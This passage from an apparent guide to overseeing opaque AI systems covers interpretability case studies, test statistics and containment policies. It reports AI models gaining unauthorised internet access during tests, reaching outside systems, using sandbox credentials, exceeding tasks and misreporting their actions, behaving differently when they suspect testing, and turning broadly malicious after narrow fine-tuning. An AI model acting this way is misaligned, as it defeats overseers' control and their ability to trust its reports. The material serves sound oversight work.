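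The causal explanation is probably right, because the researchers predicted an odd and specific fault before they found it. But a huge training set contains many odd faults, and some are harmless. To find out, Anthropic could retrain two copies of an early version, correcting the mismatched pairs for one copy and replacing the same number of unrelated examples for the other. If only the first copy stopped switching, the pairs would be the cause. Anthropic could also give a model without the problem some English prompts with Finnish answers, and see whether it started answering other English prompts in Finnish.

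The same system card describes a fault with a more direct link to training. The model kept calculating that the area of a triangle was 24 but writing 48, and its written reasoning grew more agitated. The training answer key was wrong for this problem, so the model had been rewarded for writing 48. Researchers traced the wrong answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the question. Anthropic often saw the same behaviour on other problems with wrong answer keys. This is stronger evidence than a general resemblance between data and behaviour, though rerunning the training with a corrected key would provide stronger evidence still.

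### Three puzzles and how long they took

#### Addition on a clock

In January 2022 researchers at OpenAI reported that small neural networks could memorise their practice examples, appear stuck, and much later suddenly start getting new examples right. One of the tasks was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. Nobody knew how the networks did this addition.

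A year later, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the method of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. It treats each number as an angle and combines the angles using sines and cosines. To add *a* and *b*, it scores every possible answer *c* by

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. The network does this for a few different values of *k* and adds up the scores.

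A 12-hour clock shows why the network needs more than one value of *k*. With *k* = 1, an answer that is one hour out scores 0.87, close to the right answer's score of 1. With *k* = 5, the same wrong answer scores −0.87. When the two scores are added, the right answer gets 2, the answer one hour out gets 0, and no wrong answer gets more than 1. Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation by removing parts of the calculation. Removing the values of *k* that the network relied on seriously damaged its performance, but removing others did not.

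A pattern in the weights turned out to be trigonometry and Fourier analysis, which mathematicians have used for two centuries, though it might have been mistaken for an alien concept. But later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks with a different design add numbers by another method, so an overseer can't assume that an explanation of one network applies to another.

#### Bad behaviour that spreads

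Researchers have several explanations for emergent misalignment and can't yet choose between them. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model, meaning that they trained it further, on a small set of examples containing insecure code. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, for instance by claiming that humans should be enslaved. When the researchers presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, most of this behaviour disappeared, so the code alone can't explain it. They first reported the effect in February 2025.

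One explanation is that the model already contains a pattern for a reckless or malicious speaker, and the bad examples activate it. Nadaf (2026) tested this on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Nadaf had the model read identical answers twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a cautious one, and took the difference in activations as the pattern. Fine-tuning on bad data normally made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the pattern from the activations throughout fine-tuning, 0.0% were misaligned, while removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the pattern to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

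This is good evidence that the pattern can produce the behaviour, but weaker evidence about what fine-tuning normally does. Removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in its training examples, and a model that hasn't learned that behaviour can't extend it to other subjects. Nadaf also couldn't reproduce the contrast with the security course. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version.

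Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. For 822 prompts, they measured the distance between the original model's activations on the prompt and its average activations on the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the data got more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models simply told to act evil showed no such pattern. Rewriting the data in a different format with the same content, such as turning medical advice into code, also reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

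The correlation is less precise than it sounds, because it compares averages over groups of up to 20 prompts. In three of the four datasets, prompts close to the data were also more open-ended, which may account for part of the effect. Distance can also predict where bad behaviour will appear without explaining why insecure code teaches a model malice, and not just carelessness about code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before fine-tuning predict how a model will answer particular prompts afterwards, but this doesn't explain the malice either.

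Both explanations could be partly right. The model may contain a pattern for a malicious speaker, and how strongly a prompt activates that pattern may depend on its distance from the fine-tuning data. To find out, researchers could fine-tune models on the same content in several formats, with and without Nadaf's pattern, and check whether distance still predicts the answers. Meanwhile, overseers can use the distance result by testing a fine-tuned model most heavily on prompts that resemble its new training data, while keeping some that don't.

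Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the cause of emergent misalignment was still in dispute in November 2026. They point out that supporters of each explanation have used different models, data and training methods, so nobody can test the explanations against each other. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets in the same way and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, flattery and discrimination. Models that misbehaved at nearly the same overall rate could do so in very different ways. "Emergent misalignment" may therefore be a name for several behaviours with different causes, and researchers may need to redefine what they are explaining before they can explain it.

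#### A patient's sex in a photograph of the eye

In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a neural network could predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The network's AUC was 0.97, meaning that if it were shown photographs from a randomly chosen man and woman, it would rate the man as more likely to be male 97% of the time. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues obtained a similar result in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021). At the time, clinicians still knew of no retinal feature that distinguished the sexes.

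Researchers first tried heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer. The review *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health* lists the results for networks that predict a person's sex from retinal images. Heat maps in two studies highlighted the optic disc and the blood vessels, and those in Korot and colleagues' study also highlighted the fovea, the spot that gives the sharpest vision. But a heat map shows only where the useful information is, so a doctor can't tell from it whether to look at a vessel's width, angle or colour.

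A team led by Ipek Oruc used images of this kind only as a source of ideas. The team listed 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes. Nine held up on a new set of photographs, and five of those held up again on a third. For example, men's eyes had longer vessels with more branches and a darker area around the optic disc. The Centre for Brain Health's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* reports that people who learned these features improved from 50% correct, the rate expected from guessing, to about 66%.

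Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, describe a simple formula that combines 42 measurements of colour, vessel angles and optic disc shape. It was correct for 80.4% of people aged 40 or over. They compare this with "97%" for AI, but that figure is the AUC, not the share of correct answers, so the true gap is probably smaller. They still describe the features behind the AI's predictions as elusive.

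After eight years, researchers can explain part of the result. That part looks like complexity, since it consists of many small, ordinary differences that nobody had thought to add up. But the network may use different features from the ones people have found. Researchers could check by lightening the area around the optic disc in some photographs and seeing whether the network's predictions change.

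| Behaviour | First reported | State of the explanation | Diagnosis now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks learn modular addition | January 2022 | Found for one network by January 2023 | Known mathematics in an unfamiliar form |
| Narrow fine-tuning causes broad misbehaviour | February 2025 | Disputed in November 2026 | Explanation still missing, perhaps for several behaviours |
| A network predicts sex from the retina | 2018 | Partial in March 2026 | Partly complexity, partly unknown |

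### Telling an explanation from a story fitted afterwards

People can easily invent a reason for a result they already know. If the engineers try 20 wrong theories on last month's pumps, and each has a one-in-twenty chance of fitting by luck, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The engineers can't tell that such a theory is a fluke until they test it on the next month's pumps.

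Oruc's team guarded against this by testing its ideas twice on new photographs. If all 14 ideas had been wrong, and each had a one-in-twenty chance of passing a test, there would have been about a 50% chance that at least one passed a single test, but only about a 3% chance that any passed two independent tests.

An overseer who receives an explanation should ask the people who found it:

- Did you write it down before you saw the results that support it?
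- How many other explanations did you try?
- What result would have proved you wrong? "The model was confused" is compatible with anything the model does.
- Does it predict better than a simple rule, such as flagging the oldest pumps?
- Does it also account for the system's mistakes? An explanation of the pump warnings should say something about the one in twenty that is wrong.

How good the explanation has to be depends on how the overseer will use it. A plausible guess is enough to choose the next experiment, and it may be enough to justify an easy, harmless repair. For example, Anthropic had good reason to correct the mismatched training pairs whether or not they caused the language switching, because the mismatches were errors.

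Declaring a problem solved requires showing that the behaviour stops where someone made the repair and continues in a comparison group. Even then, the behaviour may only be hidden. Domingues and colleagues mention treatments for emergent misalignment that leave models passing the standard tests but still misbehaving when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the weights of a model that was already misaligned, and the misalignment persisted after all three. The final check should therefore include prompts similar to those that first caused the problem.

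To use a system in new conditions, people need an explanation that also includes the conditions under which the behaviour will stop. If the engineers know that the pump system detects damage from sand, they can predict that it will be nearly useless at a station with clean groundwater, where pumps fail for other reasons. Knowing only that the system was right 19 times out of 20, they would not discover this until pumps there broke.

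### What it costs to use answers without explanations

In 2019 Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, introduced the term "intellectual debt" for what people take on when they use an answer before they know why it works. He modelled the term on technical debt, the extra work that programmers leave for later when they take a shortcut. Medicine has always taken on intellectual debt. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, decades before anyone could explain how it relieves pain, and patients benefited from it in the meantime.

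Zittrain is more worried about what happens when such debts add up. Someone who knows how two drugs work can often predict whether taking them together is dangerous. Without that knowledge, people have to test the combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten unexplained systems form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, before counting larger groups.

In one of Zittrain's examples, two sellers offered a biology book about flies on Amazon in 2011. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's program set its price at about 1.2706 times the first seller's. Since 0.9983 × 1.2706 is about 1.27, each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, until one copy cost more than $23 million. Both rules were simple, so anyone who saw them together could find the problem by multiplying two numbers. If the prices had come from two unexplained neural networks,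 nobody could have found the problem that way.

The water company could create a similar loop. Suppose the system does respond to how often crews log a pump's current, and the company connects it to a second system that sends crews to flagged pumps. The crews would log more readings at those pumps, which would trigger more warnings and bring more crews. Each system could still pass its own tests. An overseer should therefore keep a list of the unexplained systems in use and every person and program that relies on their output, and check it before connecting anything new.

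### Setting a budget and a date for review

Research into a missing explanation can go on indefinitely, so the overseer should decide beforehand how much to spend. Suppose an explanation would let the water company use the system at 30 more stations and save £200,000. If the engineers think they have a 30% chance of finding one within six months, the research is worth up to £60,000, plus the value of any accident prevention. A £100,000 project would then make sense only if the accident prevention is worth at least £40,000.

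Releasing the money in stages is better because reproducing the behaviour and finding the fewest conditions that produce it is usually cheap, and the results show whether further research is worth attempting. If the engineers can't reproduce the warnings after two weeks, they should look for a fault in their records before they pay for experiments on pumps.

Studying a smaller model is another way to save money, but the smaller model has to show the same behaviour. Nadaf's difficulty in reproducing the security-course contrast suggests that it may not. An explanation found in the smaller model needs at least one test on the system the overseer is responsible for.

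The overseer should set a decision rule along with the review date. If experiments have ruled out some of the rival explanations, the overseer can fund another stage. If the list is as long as it was at the start, more money for the same methods probably won't help. If the findings suggest that the system is opaque because of complexity or an alien concept instead, the overseer should switch to the response for that reason. The overseer should bring the review forward if the developers retrain the system, someone wants to use it for a new purpose, or a better research tool appears.

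The overseer also has to decide in advance what will happen if there is still no explanation by the set date. In that case, any restrictions should stay in force until someone makes a case for lifting them. It took about a year to explain how a tiny network built for research does modular addition, and the retinal predictions are still only partly explained after eight years, so the water company should choose restrictions it could operate under for a long time.

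## Limiting what the system may do until the explanation is found

The water company can keep using its system while limiting it to what its tested behaviour supports until its workings are explained. This is called behavioural containment. The company has good evidence that the system can identify pumps that are about to fail. The managers would now like it to start and stop the pumps by itself, but they have no evidence about how well it would do that.

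### Choosing the limits

Containment consists of six choices, which for the pumps might look like this:

| Choice | What the water company decides |
|---|---|
| Permitted tasks and inputs | The system may start and stop pumps, but only when every sensor reading is within the range the engineers tested |
| Access and permissions | It can send two commands to a fixed list of pumps, and has no internet connection |
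| Trusted fallback | The old timer, whose rules fit on one page, takes over if the reservoir runs low |
| Staged release | The system first only recommends commands, then controls one station with a standby pump, then several |
| Monitoring | An engineer gets an alert whenever the timer takes over, and reviews a random sample of ordinary commands every week |
| Conditions for withdrawal | The timer takes over everywhere if a command from the system leaves a customer without water |

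The choices depend on one another. The company can tolerate more bad commands if it has a reliable fallback, and should permit fewer tasks if it doesn't.

AI companies combine limits in a similar way. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic released one model in two versions. The widely available version, Fable 5.2, uses classifiers (programs that screen requests) to block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. An older Claude model answers the blocked requests instead. Organisations that need the blocked abilities can apply for access to the other version, Mythos 5.2.

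A limit may not work in practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that an Anthropic safeguard against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that nobody noticed for eleven months. An overseer should therefore test whether each forbidden connection is blocked before the system starts work, and repeat the tests on a schedule.

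Monitoring also needs someone who can act on an alert quickly. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot on 20 September 2026 from a training run that should have been offline. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours before being stopped. OpenAI then halted training, evaluations and tool use with its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions. If a system can do serious harm within minutes, an alert should pause it automatically, and people can then decide whether to restart it.

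### A simple controller that can take over

Aircraft engineers have a well-developed version of the trusted fallback, called run-time assurance. A complex controller flies the aircraft, and a monitor switches control to a much simpler controller before the aircraft leaves a safe range. Engineers must verify the monitor and the simple controller thoroughly, but they can use a complex controller that nobody can verify.

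Lui Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an early example of the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The aircraft's normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for it. Its secondary controller uses the simpler control laws of the Boeing 747, which had by then been in service for decades. Darren Cofer and colleagues extended the approach to machine learning in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020). They used a neural network to guide a taxiing aircraft and added several independent monitors. In their demonstration, the aircraft stayed safe even when the network was defective.

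Deciding when to switch is the difficult part, because the fallback needs time to work. Suppose the water company's reservoir must never fall below 30% full. The timer may need an hour to stop the level falling, and at peak demand the level drops by 12 percentage points an hour. The gauge may also read 3 points too high. The timer therefore has to take over when the gauge reads 30 + 12 + 3 = 45%. The monitor should also have its own gauge, because a fault in a shared one could give the system and the monitor the same wrong reading.

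With this arrangement, most bad commands will only waste some electricity, so the company can start using the system with much less evidence than it would need if a bad command could empty the reservoir.

Run-time assurance only works if people can measure how close the system is to causing harm and have a fallback that is safe at that moment. An AI model that gives legal advice doesn't meet the first condition, because nobody has a way to measure whether its advice is getting worse. Whether a fallback is safe can depend on circumstances. For example, an aircraft can stop safely on a taxiway but can't stop in the air. Fallbacks also become less reliable when nobody uses them, so the company should run the pumps on the timer for a day each month.

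### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London defends relying on a system's tested behaviour. London points out that medical theories about why a treatment should work have often been wrong, while unexplained treatments such as aspirin have helped patients for decades. A careful trial can therefore be a better guide than a plausible explanation. Patients would suffer if regulators required AI systems that people can understand and those systems were less accurate. London still thinks people should test a system on a particular task and restrict it to that task.

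Lithium shows how this works for medicines. American regulators approved it for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about how it stabilises mood. US law requires good evidence from controlled studies that a medicine works, but not an explanation of why. If the mechanism is unknown, the label has to say so. Lithium also comes with strict limits because a harmful dose is only slightly larger than a useful one. Doctors regularly measure the amount in a patient's blood and have to watch for other drugs that raise it, including ibuprofen and some diuretics.

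One reply to London is that acting on a system's predictions can be dangerous even if the system passes every test on past records. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a case in which researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model, made of readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The pattern was real because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. If a hospital had followed the prediction and sent them home, they would have lost the care that lowered their risk. The researchers decided that the most accurate model, a neural network, was too risky to use on patients because it might have learned the same pattern or others like it.

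London's side can rightly answer that the hospital should test what happens when doctors act on the predictions, as a drug trial tests what happens when patients take the drug. The water company should do the same with its pumps. But some patients in such a trial might die before anyone found the problem, which reading the rule revealed without harming anyone.

The comparison with medicines has two other weaknesses. First, developers may retrain an AI system every few months, while the tablets sold this year contain the same substance as those in the trial. Second, a capable AI model may recognise that it is being tested, which a tablet can't do. Researchers often hide from patients and doctors who is getting the real medicine, but nobody has an equally reliable way to hide a test from a capable model.

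### What 3,000 trials without a failure prove

If a system fails with probability *p* each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest failure rate that a clean result leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. At a million uses a day, there could still be 1,000 failures daily.

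| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the trials can't exclude, at a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. The trials aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities, since a system that fails once in a thousand uses would still complete 3,000 trials without a failure about one time in twenty. A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

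Medicine learned this from troglitazone, a diabetes drug that went on sale in the United States in 1997. None of the roughly 2,500 patients who took it in trials had liver failure, which put the upper bound on the rate at about 0.12%. Nearly two million Americans went on to take the drug, so the trials couldn't rule out more than 2,000 cases of liver failure. Doctors reported dozens of cases, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2000. About 2% of the trial patients had raised levels of liver enzymes in their blood, which was a warning. An overseer should likewise record near misses, because they are more common than disasters and show up in much smaller trials.

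The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If testers write 300 situations and reword each one ten times, and the rewording never changes the result, they learn only as much as they would from 300 trials, so the bound is 1%.

The trials must also resemble real use, which is usually the weaker assumption. Suppose the testers leave out a kind of request that makes up a tenth of real use, and the system fails on one in twenty of those requests. At a million requests a day, the system will fail 5,000 times daily in ways the testers will never see, however many trials they run.

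The bound also shows how slow a staged release can be. Suppose the water company will accept at most one dangerous command a month. At 30 stations with ten commands a day each, the system would give about 9,000 commands a month, so the engineers would need to see 27,000 commands without a dangerous one. A single station would take more than seven years to produce that many.

They can do it in 90 days if the system makes recommendations at all 30 stations while the timer keeps control. But if nobody follows the recommendations, the company can't learn how the reservoirs would respond or what the system would do next. The company therefore still needs to let the system control one station for a period, with the timer as a fallback throughout.

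### When a model suspects that it is being tested

Current AI models can consider whether they are being tested, which is a reason to doubt that tests resemble real use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of the runs in one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

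Suppose a model completed 3,000 trials without a failure, but in 2,880 of them it likewise considered that it might be in a test. If an overseer ignored those runs, only 120 would be left, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.1% to about 2.5%, or up to 25,000 failures a day at a million daily uses. This calculation is deliberately harsh, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it otherwise would. However, a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the remaining 120 runs may include some in which it did.

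It would be more useful to know how often the suspicion of being tested changes what a model does. The figures that cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* come closer to this. In Anthropic's behavioural audits, an AI investigator examined the model's internal states, and a judge scored whether awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice. The judge found a connection in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic barely estimates whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much.

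OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study in which models that often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Most people would expect the opposite, that a model behaves better when it thinks somebody is watching. The models may have ignored warnings in tests because they took the situation for an exercise in which doing so was harmless. Anthropic's four incidents involved a related danger, since the models' instructions described a simulation while their actions affected real computers. Test results can therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic, but they are still useful because models that did better in OpenAI's tests also tended to do better in real use.

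An improvement in a model's test results can be hard to interpret. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running programs safely. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 and its sister version also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Mythos 5.2 may have become much better behaved, or better at spotting this kind of test, and the percentages alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

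Some testers have responded by concluding very little when a test finds no problems. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the evaluation company Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in an early version of the model. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't consider the result much evidence either way.

An overseer can reduce the problem by testing with material from real use. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has different models continue from the same point. Such tests contain fewer clues that the model is being tested, although OpenAI notes that simulated responses from software tools can still reveal it. The overseer can also compare how a model behaves on the same kind of task in tests and in a small, supervised release. If the behavior differs, the release results should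 count for more.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. An overseer who relies on monitoring a system in real use should plant known examples of bad behaviour, measure what share the monitor catches, and repeat this for every new model. If the share falls, the overseer should cut the system's permissions until the monitoring improves.

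### Two decisions about the most capable models

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was unlikely as of July 2026. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its efforts to train the models to behave well. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. (The review was a fairly light one, based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.)

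If a system is safe because it can't do much harm, the next version may not be, even if the developers train it in the same way and keep every safeguard in place. An overseer who relies on limited capability should measure that capability again for each new version and whenever someone gives the system new tools.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking, and sometimes didn't accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

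Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at complex tasks and gave up less easily, but was worse at staying within limits. Jain described the difficulty of getting an agent to push through obstacles without exceeding its permission. OpenAI didn't know what had caused the decline and planned to investigate. Withholding the model was the strictest form of containment. Releasing it with more limits would have been a poor solution, since the fault was a tendency to ignore limits.

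### What containment costs, and who wants to relax it

Containment limits a system's benefits as well as its harms. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners for defensive work until June, when it had stronger cybersecurity safeguards and made the models generally available. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the delay probably used up much of the company's lead of several months over competitors, but also gave many companies time to secure their systems.

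Amodei also says that Anthropic's biology safeguards block many harmless requests because the company wants them to miss almost no dangerous ones, and that competitors use this as a selling point. Such mistakes are hard to avoid when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 100 of every million requests are dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of them while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It will block 99 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

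These drawbacks create pressure to loosen the limits, and the pressure tends to grow. Blocked users complain every day, while nobody can point to an accident that a limit prevented. A year without harm also makes a limit look unnecessary. If the water company's system does no harm in a year with the timer in place, the company has learned that the combination is safe, but very little about how the system would behave without the timer.

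A developer can sometimes loosen a limit without losing protection. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. To check such a claim, an overseer should ask what share of dangerous requests the classifier still catches, because a classifier that missed more of them would also block fewer requests.

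Companies can also loosen their commitments. Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin, who charges that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy abandoned a promise to slow down or stop, whatever competitors did, if the company couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei defends the change, saying the company needs flexibility. He has a point, since a rule written for one generation of models may be wrong for the next. But a company that can revise its own rule when following it becomes burdensome gives outsiders little reason to rely on that rule.

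### Writing down when to tighten and when to lift

The overseer should write the criteria before the results come in, while nobody knows whom they will inconvenience. The water company's might be:

| What happens | What the company does |
|---|---|
| A command from the system leaves a customer without water | The timer takes over at every station that day |
| The timer has to take over at one station more than twice in a week | That station goes back to recommendations only |
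| The developers retrain the system | Every station goes back to recommendations until the new version passes the tests |
| The alert fails a monthly drill | The timer takes over until the alert works |
| The system makes 27,000 recommendations without a dangerous one | It may control one station that has a standby pump |
| It controls that station for a year without harm, and the engineers have looked into every takeover | It may control five stations |
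| The engineers find an explanation that predicts where the system will fail, and it holds up in new cases | The company lifts the limits that the explanation makes unnecessary |

Each line specifies something people can observe and the action that follows. Vaguer criteria lead to arguments after the fact. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it is unclear which result would have counted as crossing a threshold.

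Thresholds sometimes need to change, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated ones for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. When an overseer changes a threshold, it makes sense to publish the reason and to report the next results against both the old and new thresholds, so that readers can see whether the change affected the verdict.

Tightening limits should be easier than lifting them. Any engineer on duty should be able to switch the pumps back to the timer without asking permission, because a needless day on the timer does little harm. The company should need the written evidence and the agreement of someone who doesn't gain from the expansion before it lifts a limit. It should also lift only one limit at a time. If it adds four stations and widens the range of permitted readings in the same week, and takeovers then increase, the engineers won't know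 which change to reverse.

Permission should also expire. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for authorisation that people have to renew, along with staged deployment and live monitoring, because tests before release can no longer be the main safeguard. If the water company granted permission for one year, someone would have to review that year's takeovers, near misses and retraining before the system could continue. If nobody did so by the review date, the pumps would go back to the timer.

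## Choosing a response when the diagnosis is uncertain

An overseer often has to choose a response before anyone is sure why the system is opaque. If the diagnosis is wrong, the way the response fails depends on the real source:

| Response | Real source | What happens | What the overseer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting into parts | Alien concept | The unnamed pattern ends up inside one part | Judges agree about most parts but can't judge one of them, however finely they split it |
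| Splitting into parts | Missing explanation | Each part looks sensible, but nobody learns why the system behaves as it does | Every part passes, but the verdicts don't help anyone predict new cases |
| Teaching | Complexity | Learners already know every concept, and run out of time or memory | They do well on short cases, or when they have a whole day, and badly on long ones |
| Teaching | Missing explanation | Learners pick up habits that copy the system | They agree with the system even when it is wrong, and do badly in new conditions |
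| Translating | Complexity | A short description leaves out most of what matters | The definition needs another exception for every new batch of cases |
| Translating | Missing explanation | The translator makes up a plausible reason | The description is fluent but fails on new cases |
| Research | Complexity | Researchers look for one hidden cause among thousands of ordinary ones | Every experiment explains a little, and none explains much |
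| Research | Alien concept | Researchers find the pattern but have no word for it | They can predict and alter the behaviour but can't tell anyone else what to look for |

A mismatched response does the most harm when it seems to work, because the overseer then stops looking. This can easily happen when people study a model's internals. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found "significant" activity because it didn't correct for the huge number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks. Heat maps, sparse autoencoders and several other methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

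An overseer can test an explanation of a trained network by running the same method on a network of the same design with random weights. If the explanation of the random network looks just as good, the overseer should disregard the original explanation. An explanation that passes this test may still be wrong, because several incompatible explanations can fit a trained network equally well.

Translation can go wrong in the same way. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) taught a model invented facts about invented people, then had verbalisers try to read those facts from its activations. The verbalisers scored zero on every kind of fact. When Li and colleagues taught the facts only to the verbaliser, it gave the invented answers 12% to 50% of the time, as if it had read them from the model's activations. The study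 covered small models and methods that predate natural language autoencoders, but an overseer can usefully check any verbaliser by giving another copy only the text, without the activations, and seeing whether it does as well.

### Comparing the losses

Suppose a port uses an AI system to decide which arriving cargo ships may dock without an inspection. The system has a good record, but the inspectors can't see why it clears one ship and stops another. After some tests, they estimate a 50% chance that the reason is complexity, a 30% chance that it is an alien concept, and a 20% chance that it is a missing explanation.

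The port's managers are considering four responses. They could split the system's decisions into parts for inspectors to judge, and let it work freely once the parts pass. They could first teach or translate the system's concepts, then do the same. They could fund research under full containment, inspecting every ship in the meantime. Or they could split the decisions under light containment, letting the system clear only familiar types of ship while inspectors check a random tenth of those.

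For each response and each possible source, the managers estimate the loss from staff time, delays and accidents, in units of £10,000. A response's expected loss is the average of its losses across the sources, weighted by the probability of each source. For plain decomposition it is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 43.

| Response | Loss if complexity | Loss if alien concept | Loss if missing explanation | Expected loss |
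|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decompose | 10 | 60 | 100 | 43 |
| Teach or translate | 40 | 15 | 80 | 40.5 |
| Research with full containment | 50 | 40 | 20 | 41 |
| Decompose under light containment | 18 | 35 | 45 | 28.5 |

Choosing the response that suits the most likely source of opacity can be a poor strategy. Here the most likely source is complexity, which calls for plain decomposition, but that response has the highest expected loss of the four. Complexity is the wrong diagnosis half the time, and the loss in those cases is large.

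Light containment has the lowest expected loss, even though it comes second in every column and so wouldn't be the best choice if the managers knew the source. Managers who insist on settling the diagnosis before they discuss responses may never consider it.

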